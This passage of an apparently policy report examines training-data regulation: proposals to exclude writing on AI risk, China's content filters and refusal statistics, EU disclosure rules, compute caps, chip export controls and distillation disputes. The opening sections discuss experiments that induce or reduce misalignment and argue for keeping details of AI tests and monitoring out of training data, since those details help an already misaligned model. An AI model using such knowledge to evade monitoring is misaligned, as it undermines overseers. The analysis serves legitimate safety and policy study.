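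The technique did not work robustly in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and wording similar to the label could bring the bad behaviour back. Openly instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, then dropping the instruction afterwards, was simpler and worked at least as well. Even so, a filter for descriptions of misaligned AI would have removed the documents that reduced misalignment in the largest successful test. As with insecure code, the effect depended on the explanation around the bad behaviour, which a list of forbidden subjects does not cover.

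A broad exclusion would also be hard to define, and it would make the model less useful to people who study AI safety. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed nearly all discussion of AI, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from removing writing on risk, which is the part the proposal targets.

On this evidence, a law against training models on writing about AI risk would be a mistake. Developers have a much better case for keeping the details of their own tests and monitoring systems out of training data, because those details are few, easy to identify and most useful to a model that is already misaligned.

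### Narrowing the pool of human text

Quintin Pope worried that broad limits on human data would make models less reliable at learning human values through imitation. The experiments support his assumption that pretraining matters. Tice and colleagues created differences during pretraining that survived later training, at least of the simple kind they used. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a single run with Qwen3-32B in which desired behaviour persisted better through later unrelated training if the developer began teaching it before fine-tuning.

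The 4chan result also supports him, because it suggests that writing by people whose conduct no developer wants to copy may still contribute something useful to a model's understanding. A law that removed an entire style of human writing from training data could therefore make a model harder to correct later, even if the style was not admirable.

But the experiments also support Jaime Sevilla's reply that developers can deliberately obtain the data most useful for alignment. The documents that improved behaviour most were synthetic, made up about 1% of the training data, and worked when added at the end of training. If alignment mainly needs clear examples of how an AI should act, losing some human text may do little damage.

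Pope was concerned with subtler things, such as how different people think and what they care about, which a choice between two actions in a scenario about AI does not measure. None of the four groups of experiments varied how many people, or which people, wrote the human text. Researchers could start with Kandpal and colleagues' matched models, trained on openly licensed text and on ordinary web pages. They could give both the same fine-tuning and compare how well each recognises the values of people unlike those who wrote most of its training text.

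## Laws on the content and disclosure of training data

China and the European Union already regulate training data, but not mainly to prevent misaligned or dangerous AI. China limits what the data may contain, largely to stop chatbots from producing political material that the Communist Party objects to. The EU mostly requires developers to disclose what data they used and to respect copyright.

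### China's limits on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Developers must also ensure that their training data is lawful. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

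TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the detailed tests in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for the Article 17 assessment.

A company must assess a source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the company must check the data again and filter what it keeps. The banned content falls under 29 headings. Eight cover politics and public order, including subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven cover harm to individuals, such as defamation. The document also barred companies from training on anything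 that China's internet controls block.

The company then tests the whole dataset and the finished model.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
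| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test is meant to stop companies from blocking every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other topics.

A national standard with the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has applied since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5% rule and applies the two data tests separately to text, images, audio and video. Its rules on sources no longer mention blocked information. The standard is officially only recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with the regulator.

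Companies can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, a company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign an in-house report, which the company submits with its filing. Failing one provision does not automatically block the service. The company can explain the failure and describe how it will comply, or prove that another method works equally well.

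The CAC can fine companies or shut them down. Its audits focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment account quoted by Pan and Xu. The regulator has also intervened over data, and after a campaign from April to July 2025 it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict standards for web crawling.

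It is unclear how closely other companies follow the rules. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that companies racing to release new models will comply.

### What the sampling can detect

The manual test allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. If 5% of a dataset were banned material, a random sample would contain about 200 such items, and the dataset would pass only about once in 500 attempts. So the test measures common material well.

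Sampling is much worse at finding rare material than common material. If one item in 100,000 described how to make a weapon, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 4% chance of including one. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the classifier rated 0.94% of documents as more likely than not to contain weapons-related biology. Even if China had banned that subject, the unfiltered dataset could have met both pass marks.

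China's headings do not include weapons knowledge. TC260 told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no data test for these abilities. The 5% rule is an arbitrary defence against these dangers. The rule against discriminatory text might even make models harder to correct, if the benefit Li and colleagues found from adding 4chan posts also holds for larger models.

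Companies could also evade the 5% rule by combining sources, since a published dataset or a data supplier can count as one source. A collection of 100,000 items with 8% banned material would fail, but mixing it with 100,000 clean items would lower the share to 4%. The company would still have to filter the mixture.

A companion standard on training data may be more useful for AI safety. Its draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires companies to record the source of every sample. For AI-generated text, they must record the model's version and when they obtained the text. An inspector could use these records to identify and test the model that generated the text, to guard against subliminal learning. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text by that December.

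### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered subjects such as protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

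Refusals are rarer when prompts cover a wider range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. The refusals were concentrated on topics such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

The Chinese models might refuse sensitive questions because decades of censorship left little Chinese text on those subjects. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The Chinese models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in technical quality is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 measures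 took effect, refused least of the Chinese models, though its academic origins might also explain this. Pan and Xu think government requirements are probably an important cause but stress that their comparison cannot prove it.

The language test does not rule out an effect from pretraining. A model can use in one language what it learned in another, and a company that follows the 5% rule filters its English data too.

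The way a model fails can also suggest whether data was missing from its training. A model that declines to discuss a dissident has usually recognised the name, so it must have learned something about the person. Invented answers fit better with missing data. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Some apparent refusals may also reflect a lack of information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but answers marked as refusals sometimes said only that the model did not know the person.

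*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese models with political requests that differed only in their setting. The models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse to help organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. They also refused some mild criticism, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked. Since the models had the relevant knowledge, this suggests that the refusals come mainly from later training or separate filtering software. Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot show which stage is responsible.

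Pretraining may have more influence on how a model portrays people and institutions. Liu and colleagues cite research that found state-controlled media in training datasets and showed that such text makes a model more favourable to the leaders it promotes. But developers still have choices. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international ones.

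### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both duties cover open-weight models. The Act does not ban any subject from the training data of general-purpose models.

Under the European Commission's template for the summary, developers name the main datasets they used and state whether they trained on users' data or synthetic data. For scraped text, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template gives only three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Talkie, with 260 billion tokens, and the larger Olmo 3, with 5.5 trillion, would both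 fall into that range.

The copyright policy must explain how the developer identifies and respects opt-outs. EU law allows text and data mining of works that a developer can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for example in a robots.txt file. The Act's introductory text applies the policy requirement wherever the training took place. This would prevent developers from avoiding the rule by training abroad, but introductory text cannot create a legal duty by itself.

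Anyone can see whether a developer has published a summary, but few outsiders could tell whether it is complete. The Commission's AI Office can demand more detailed documents on how the developer obtained, selected and filtered its data, though most open-weight models are exempt from this requirement. Under the Act's introductory text, the Office should not check copyright compliance work by work. China's standard has a more direct test. An inspector checks 100 items that the company collected itself and fails the company if the owner of any item had forbidden its collection.

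The EU AI Act treats the size of a dataset mainly as evidence of risk. The developer of a model above the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset, but a large dataset does not trigger these duties by itself.

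The size of the dataset adds little information once the Commission knows the compute and the number of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ operations to train processed about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission might be able to use the "quality" criterion to consider a small model trained on unusually dangerous data, but the Act doesn't explain how to judge quality. A specialised biological model probably wouldn't be covered anyway, because these duties apply only to general-purpose models.

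The Commission could not enforce any of these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then the Commission can enforce the summary requirement only against newer models.

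### Five further measures

Hausenloy and colleagues propose rules aimed at dangerous capabilities, which governments would introduce in three phases. The first phase uses canary tokens, random strings that publishers hide in pages containing dangerous information. A publisher registers the string with an authority, which privately tells developers to search their data for it and discard any document that contains it.

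An inspector could sometimes detect a breach from the finished model alone. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can complete one has almost certainly trained on text containing it. A model that fails may still have trained on the text, because it may not memorise a string it saw once. A developer could also evade the test by deleting the strings and keeping the rest of the text. A leak of the register would be dangerous, since anyone could use the strings to search for the pages.

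The second phase adds mandatory reporting and identity checks. Developers above a certain size would give an auditor their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, which is much more than the EU summary requires. The auditor could run its own filter over the data but would still have to confirm that the developer had trained on those datasets and nothing else.

Hausenloy and colleagues point to an emerging method called proof of training data. The developer records its data and saves copies of the model during training, and an inspector repeats parts of the process to see whether the results match. A small secret addition would probably be harder to find than a completely different dataset, and the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* shows that a small amount of text can restore some dangerous knowledge.

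Companies that sell data would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and keep records that an inspector could audit. These checks would not cover data that developers scrape or generate themselves. A threshold based only on the amount of data sold could miss a small but dangerous dataset, so the rules would also need to name sensitive types of data.

If these measures prove insufficient, the third phase would make filtering and dataset security compulsory. A government safety agency would write the filtering criteria, and auditors would check the results. The auditors would need a random sample of about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding even one example of material that makes up one in 100,000. They would probably have to rely on classifiers, which also make mistakes, or test the finished model.

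Dataset security means using access controls, encryption and audits to prevent theft of datasets and of the programs that generate synthetic data. Inspectors already know how to check such measures, but requiring them would not limit what the dataset's owner trains on. Outsiders can also extract some training text by prompting a trained model, and Hausenloy and colleagues know of few, if any, established defences against this.

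Leaving filtering until last would limit what it could achieve, because unfiltered open-weight models released during the first two phases would stay public.

### Judging risk by data as well as model size

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should assess a model and its data together. They imagine a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about designing chemical weapons. A much smaller model with the right data could be more dangerous.

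They support this with cases where small models beat larger ones. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of identifying objects in pictures, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They also note that in less than a year, image classifiers became more accurate while the calculations needed to process a single image fell by 42%. This is weak evidence about thresholds for training compute, because it doesn't measure the calculations used in training. The examples show that such thresholds can miss specialised models, but not that a small model can match the largest ones across many subjects.

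Gupta and colleagues use "data" to include what a model receives after training, such as a company's files or documents in a prompt. A model can retrieve sensitive facts from this material or combine harmless facts into something dangerous. A restriction on training data would not cover this material, and *Deep Ignorance* found the same weakness in filtered models.

Their proposed test separates fluency from correctness. A model first needs enough parameters to produce well-formed answers. After that, they suggest, better data improves its accuracy more than additional parameters do. An assessor would plot the model's performance on each risky task, then decide whether to shrink the model or remove particular data. The test was still under development when they wrote, and they gave no example of a regulator using it.

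An inspector would need access to the model and its data, and an agreed list of risky tasks. Gupta and colleagues suggest standard records of where each dataset came from and what it contains, but a developer could leave something out. They also want governments to apply existing laws on classified information, personal data and child sexual abuse material to AI training. Those laws would give an inspector clearer definitions than a general ban on harmful data, but the inspector would still need access to the dataset to find a breach.

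### Content rules and control of speech

China's word lists, classifiers and sampling tests would work for almost any subject. A government could use them to remove instructions for making weapons, or start with those and later remove political criticism too. The scope of China's filter can change without a new law on AI, because the political section of its list ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" and companies must update their keywords at least weekly.

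Filtering before pretraining would also make censorship harder to notice. When a model refuses to answer, the user can at least see that something is being withheld. A model that never learned about a protest may give an incomplete or made-up answer, and the user may have no reason to suspect a political cause.

Such censorship could also be harder to reverse. Filtering proved durable in *Deep Ignorance*, and that durability would equally help a government that wanted to suppress political history. Chinese developers seem to rely mostly on controls added after pretraining, which users of open-weight models have a better chance of removing. If a developer filtered the history out before pretraining and then published the weights, the gap would affect users in every country. Someone with the missing text could fill the gap by further training, but they would have to notice it first.

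Rules on recording sources can also help a government monitor its citizens. The 2024 Chinese draft requires companies that train on users' conversations to keep each user's identification number with the data. Inspectors could use this number to confirm that the user had consented, but it could also let the police identify who wrote a particular message.

Hausenloy and colleagues rely on reporting and public oversight as checks on decisions about what counts as harmful. These offer little protection where the government also controls public debate. A law could reduce the risk of political misuse by listing only a few narrow subjects and letting an independent court remove items, much as the Biosecurity Data Level plan would let scientists appeal. Publishing the full list would make political additions easier to spot, but the entries on weapons could also show attackers what to look for. Some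 of the list would probably have to stay secret, so the court would need judges or experts with clearance to read it.

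## Chip export controls and training on other models' outputs

The Chinese government limits what Chinese AI companies' training data may contain, and the US government has limited which chips those companies can buy since October 2022. The US export controls are the longest-running compute restriction on AI, so they provide the best evidence of how scarce chips change the models developers build. They have also led to a dispute about data, in which American companies accuse Chinese rivals of making up for scarce compute by training on American models' outputs.

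### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export chips above certain performance levels to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its first rule covered chips based on their processing speed and how quickly they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections to other chips. BIS tightened the thresholds a year later to catch such chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as it has since November 2023.

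These rules covered buying chips but left Chinese companies free to rent time on chips that others owned abroad. The Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but that May, days before the requirement was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*, data centres then multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power remotely.

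The US government also reversed its policy on direct sales. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the export limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump cleared the more powerful H200 for sale to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review. The conditions published in the Federal Register include a cap on volume at 50% of what the exporter ships of the same product to American customers, and a check of every shipment by an independent laboratory.

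On 16 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew Biden's unenforced rule and began requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before leasing significant amounts of advanced Nvidia computing power to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or stop. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

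The new rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). This exemption will be hard to police because Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also train advanced models. Congress may go further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* lists four export-control bills that senior Republicans want in the annual defence act, which was due for a vote in December 2026.

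### Approved, rented and smuggled chips

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made these figures public in November.

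Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Sales then rose. izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, citing Reuters, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and Beijing had also restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

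Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An H200 performs roughly as many operations per second as an H100, so the licences Washington approved in six months could have added more compute than the median estimate for all smuggling up to then.

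Trade records support the view that smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In one criminal case, an American officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to check a company's servers. The indictment alleges that the company showed the officer dummies with labels peeled from the real servers, which it had sent to China. The United States had eight such officers worldwide in 2025. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that there should be 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later.

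The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that in 2026 China gets 24% of its AI compute from chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled chips. If so, nearly half of China's AI compute comes through routes that the early controls failed to close. All such figures are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents its own total as likely accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody knows how much compute China rents or smuggles.

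The controls have worked better against Chinese chip production than against smuggling. They restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips, and a country needs many years to replace a chip supply chain, whereas it can smuggle finished chips one server at a time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Designing a model for scarce chips

Barnett's third premise was that AI built when compute is scarce would differ from AI built when data is scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a partial test, because its engineers have explained how their hardware affected their designs.

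The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 2,048 H800 chips. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that part of the network is divided into many blocks and each token is sent to only a few of them. As a result, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the 6 × N × D rule, counting only the parameters in use, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The larger Apertus model trained on about as many tokens and took almost twice as much compute.

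A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), ties some design choices directly to the H800. To comply with American rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training, a common method that splits each layer's calculations across several chips and depends on fast links. The network between servers was slower still, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

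Other choices DeepSeek made would save resources on any chip. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and it compressed the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps while it writes. Google researchers had trained very large mixtures of experts by 2021, before the controls began. Scarce hardware probably led DeepSeek to go further with methods that the whole industry was exploring.

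A developer short of data would do the opposite, building a large model that takes a lot of compute to run and training it on little text. DeepSeek-V3, which takes little compute to run, was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter in use. Under the cap of 1 trillion tokens considered earlier, the corrected Chinchilla formula implied that a developer could match a model of Apertus's size only by building one with about 1.5 trillion parameters, which would be trained on two-thirds of a token per parameter. Barnett's premise therefore holds for model design.

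DeepSeek's reports give no sign that scarce compute changes a model's values. The report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) does acknowledge that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models, and attributes this to fewer total training operations. DeepSeek's models also often refuse political questions, which Pan and Xu think is probably due in large part to Chinese government requirements on content. Of the two kinds of restriction on DeepSeek, the chip controls mainly affected the cost and breadth of its models, while the content rules seem to have affected what the models would say.

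The controls may also have changed what Chinese companies try to build. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan described a Chinese industry more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on AGI. He attributed this partly to limited compute and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese factories that adopt efficient open models generate industrial data that nobody else has, and that this advantage depends less and less on having the best chips. If the commission is right, the chip controls have encouraged China to accumulate data, which they don't restrict.

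#### The lag behind the frontier

Researchers in the United States and China estimate that the best American models are roughly six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to Mint. That lead is short after four years of export controls, but nobody knows how large it would be without them, so it is not a measure of how well they worked. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation have all helped to shorten the lead.

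If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, or about 3.7-fold in six months. A Chinese developer six months behind the leaders would therefore be training as if it had a little over a quarter of their effective compute.

It is also uncertain which chips the Chinese companies used to develop their models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, that would not prove the chips were smuggled, because the companies might have rented them abroad while that was still legal.

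### How algorithmic progress erodes a compute cap

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs directly. A cap of this kind loosens every year without anyone amending it, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP permits after *t* years what would once have taken

10²⁵ × *g*^*t* operations.

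With a threefold yearly gain, a training run at the cap can achieve after three years what once took 27 times as much compute, or 216 times as much with a sixfold gain. To hold the permitted capability constant, a legislator would have to divide the cap by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the number of H100 chips needed to complete the largest permitted run in 100 days, assuming that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The original cap corresponds to about 2,900 chips.

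| Yearly gain | Erosion after 3 years | Erosion after 5 years | Cap needed after 3 years (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 2.8 | 22 | 172 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 3 | 27 | 243 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 4.6 × 10²² | 13 |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that effective compute doubles about every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* adopts their estimate. After three years the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 27, so a law could not reliably schedule reductions in advance. Someone would have to keep measuring efficiency and adjusting the limit.

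Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. Thirteen chips fit in two servers, which are much easier to hide than a large data centre. At the sixfold rate, a cap that held capability constant would fall within three years to about twice the size of the training run for talkie, which a small team trained as an experiment.

A compute cap may itself affect how quickly more efficient methods weaken it. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict cap could slow the discovery of better ones. But DeepSeek's experience suggests that scarce compute can also push engineers to find savings sooner. No one has measured which effect is larger.

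#### Two arguments that compute limits will not hold

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, disputes the assumption behind both the European compute threshold and the American one that Trump revoked, which is that the size of a training run is the main sign of a model's capability. Companies had begun to get better results by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which uses compute after training. The European Act counts the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks a regulator would have to interpret that wording quite broadly to include this new source of capability. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if huge training runs are no longer necessary, in which case a regulator could no longer simply watch a few well-known laboratories.

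His evidence that progress from pretraining had stalled consisted largely of press reports and the views of prominent researchers, and training compute for the largest models has kept growing quickly since he wrote. The legal problem remains, because a model can now gain ability in ways that a count of training operations misses. This problem affects chip controls less than thresholds, because a model needs chips to reason for longer, whether or not a law calls this training.

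*Meek Models* makes a mathematical argument from diminishing returns. It uses a formula for how well a model predicts text when a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

L is again the loss and C is effective compute. Every tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The paper then compares two hypothetical developers who both start with $1,000. The modest one spends the same amount on each new model, while the leader spends about 3.6 times more each year. For both, chip performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold.

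On these figures, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. With an older scaling formula, it peaks after about ten years. The paper's own data are mixed. Among models that users can run at a fixed low price, the best have been catching up with the overall leaders. When models are sorted by size instead, as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seems constant or growing.

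A small gap in loss can still make a large difference on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and the second about 13%. *Meek Models* likewise calculates that a leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. It also acknowledges that its argument concerns models learning from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns from, and the paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds when models are trained in these ways.

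Chip controls can still delay progress at the frontier, so neither argument shows that they are useless. But developers who are short of chips can catch up faster by training on the output of a model that someone else has already paid to develop than by waiting for better algorithms.

### Borrowing from another model

A developer who distils a stronger model keeps that model's good answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and fine-tunes a weaker model on both. The weaker model then learns methods that the stronger one may have needed much trial and error to learn.

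DeepSeek measured the benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs in its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025). It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1, its strongest reasoning model at the time. The first copy scored 47.0% on a set of American mathematics competition problems, and the second scored 72.6%.

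Most distillation is uncontroversial. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, that OpenAI sells distillation tools, and that the Allen Institute used distillation for Olmo 3. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

Unauthorised distillation weakens a compute restriction because producing reasoning takes chips, as the energy figures for Olmo 3 showed. A company that buys an American model's reasoning gets the results of calculations on chips it may be unable to buy. This is economically close to renting those chips, which BIS restricted in November 2026.

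Training on another model's outputs also weakens data restrictions, because a developer barred from training on certain books can instead train on the answers of a model that was trained on them. The new model usually acquires only part of the first model's knowledge, since it learns from answers to particular questions. A rule against copying other companies' models this way would not cover synthetic data that a company generates with its own models.

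### What American laboratories alleged

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. By October it had named seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the company's counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (millions) |
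|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | June to July | More than 3.4 |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 1,000 answer tokens (a made-up figure for illustration), the total would be about 151 billion tokens. That is 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, and fine-tuning a model like V3 on all 151 billion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations, far below any threshold in force. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its engineering and research, so some of the exchanges may not have been training data.

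OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. It said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity by more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group to people connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on output from OpenAI's leading model, and notes that the claim rests largely on anonymous sources.

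Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the US government's accusations in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own technological strength.

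Outsiders cannot check most of this. Nobody has published the server logs or the Chinese companies' training data, and two models can sound alike without copying because the web now contains so much chatbot-written text. The accusers also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals. However, Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by blocking these customers, which makes its accusation more credible than an ordinary complaint about competition. Large-scale copying seems likely, but how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less certain.

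### What governments did

In April 2026, the White House accused Beijing of "industrial-scale" theft from American AI laboratories, according to The Spectator Australia's *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and call distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory recommends defences to American companies but imposes no legal duties.

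The existing limits on distillation are mostly contractual. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. These terms are a company's own restriction on training data by source, and no court has yet ruled on the alleged breaches of them.

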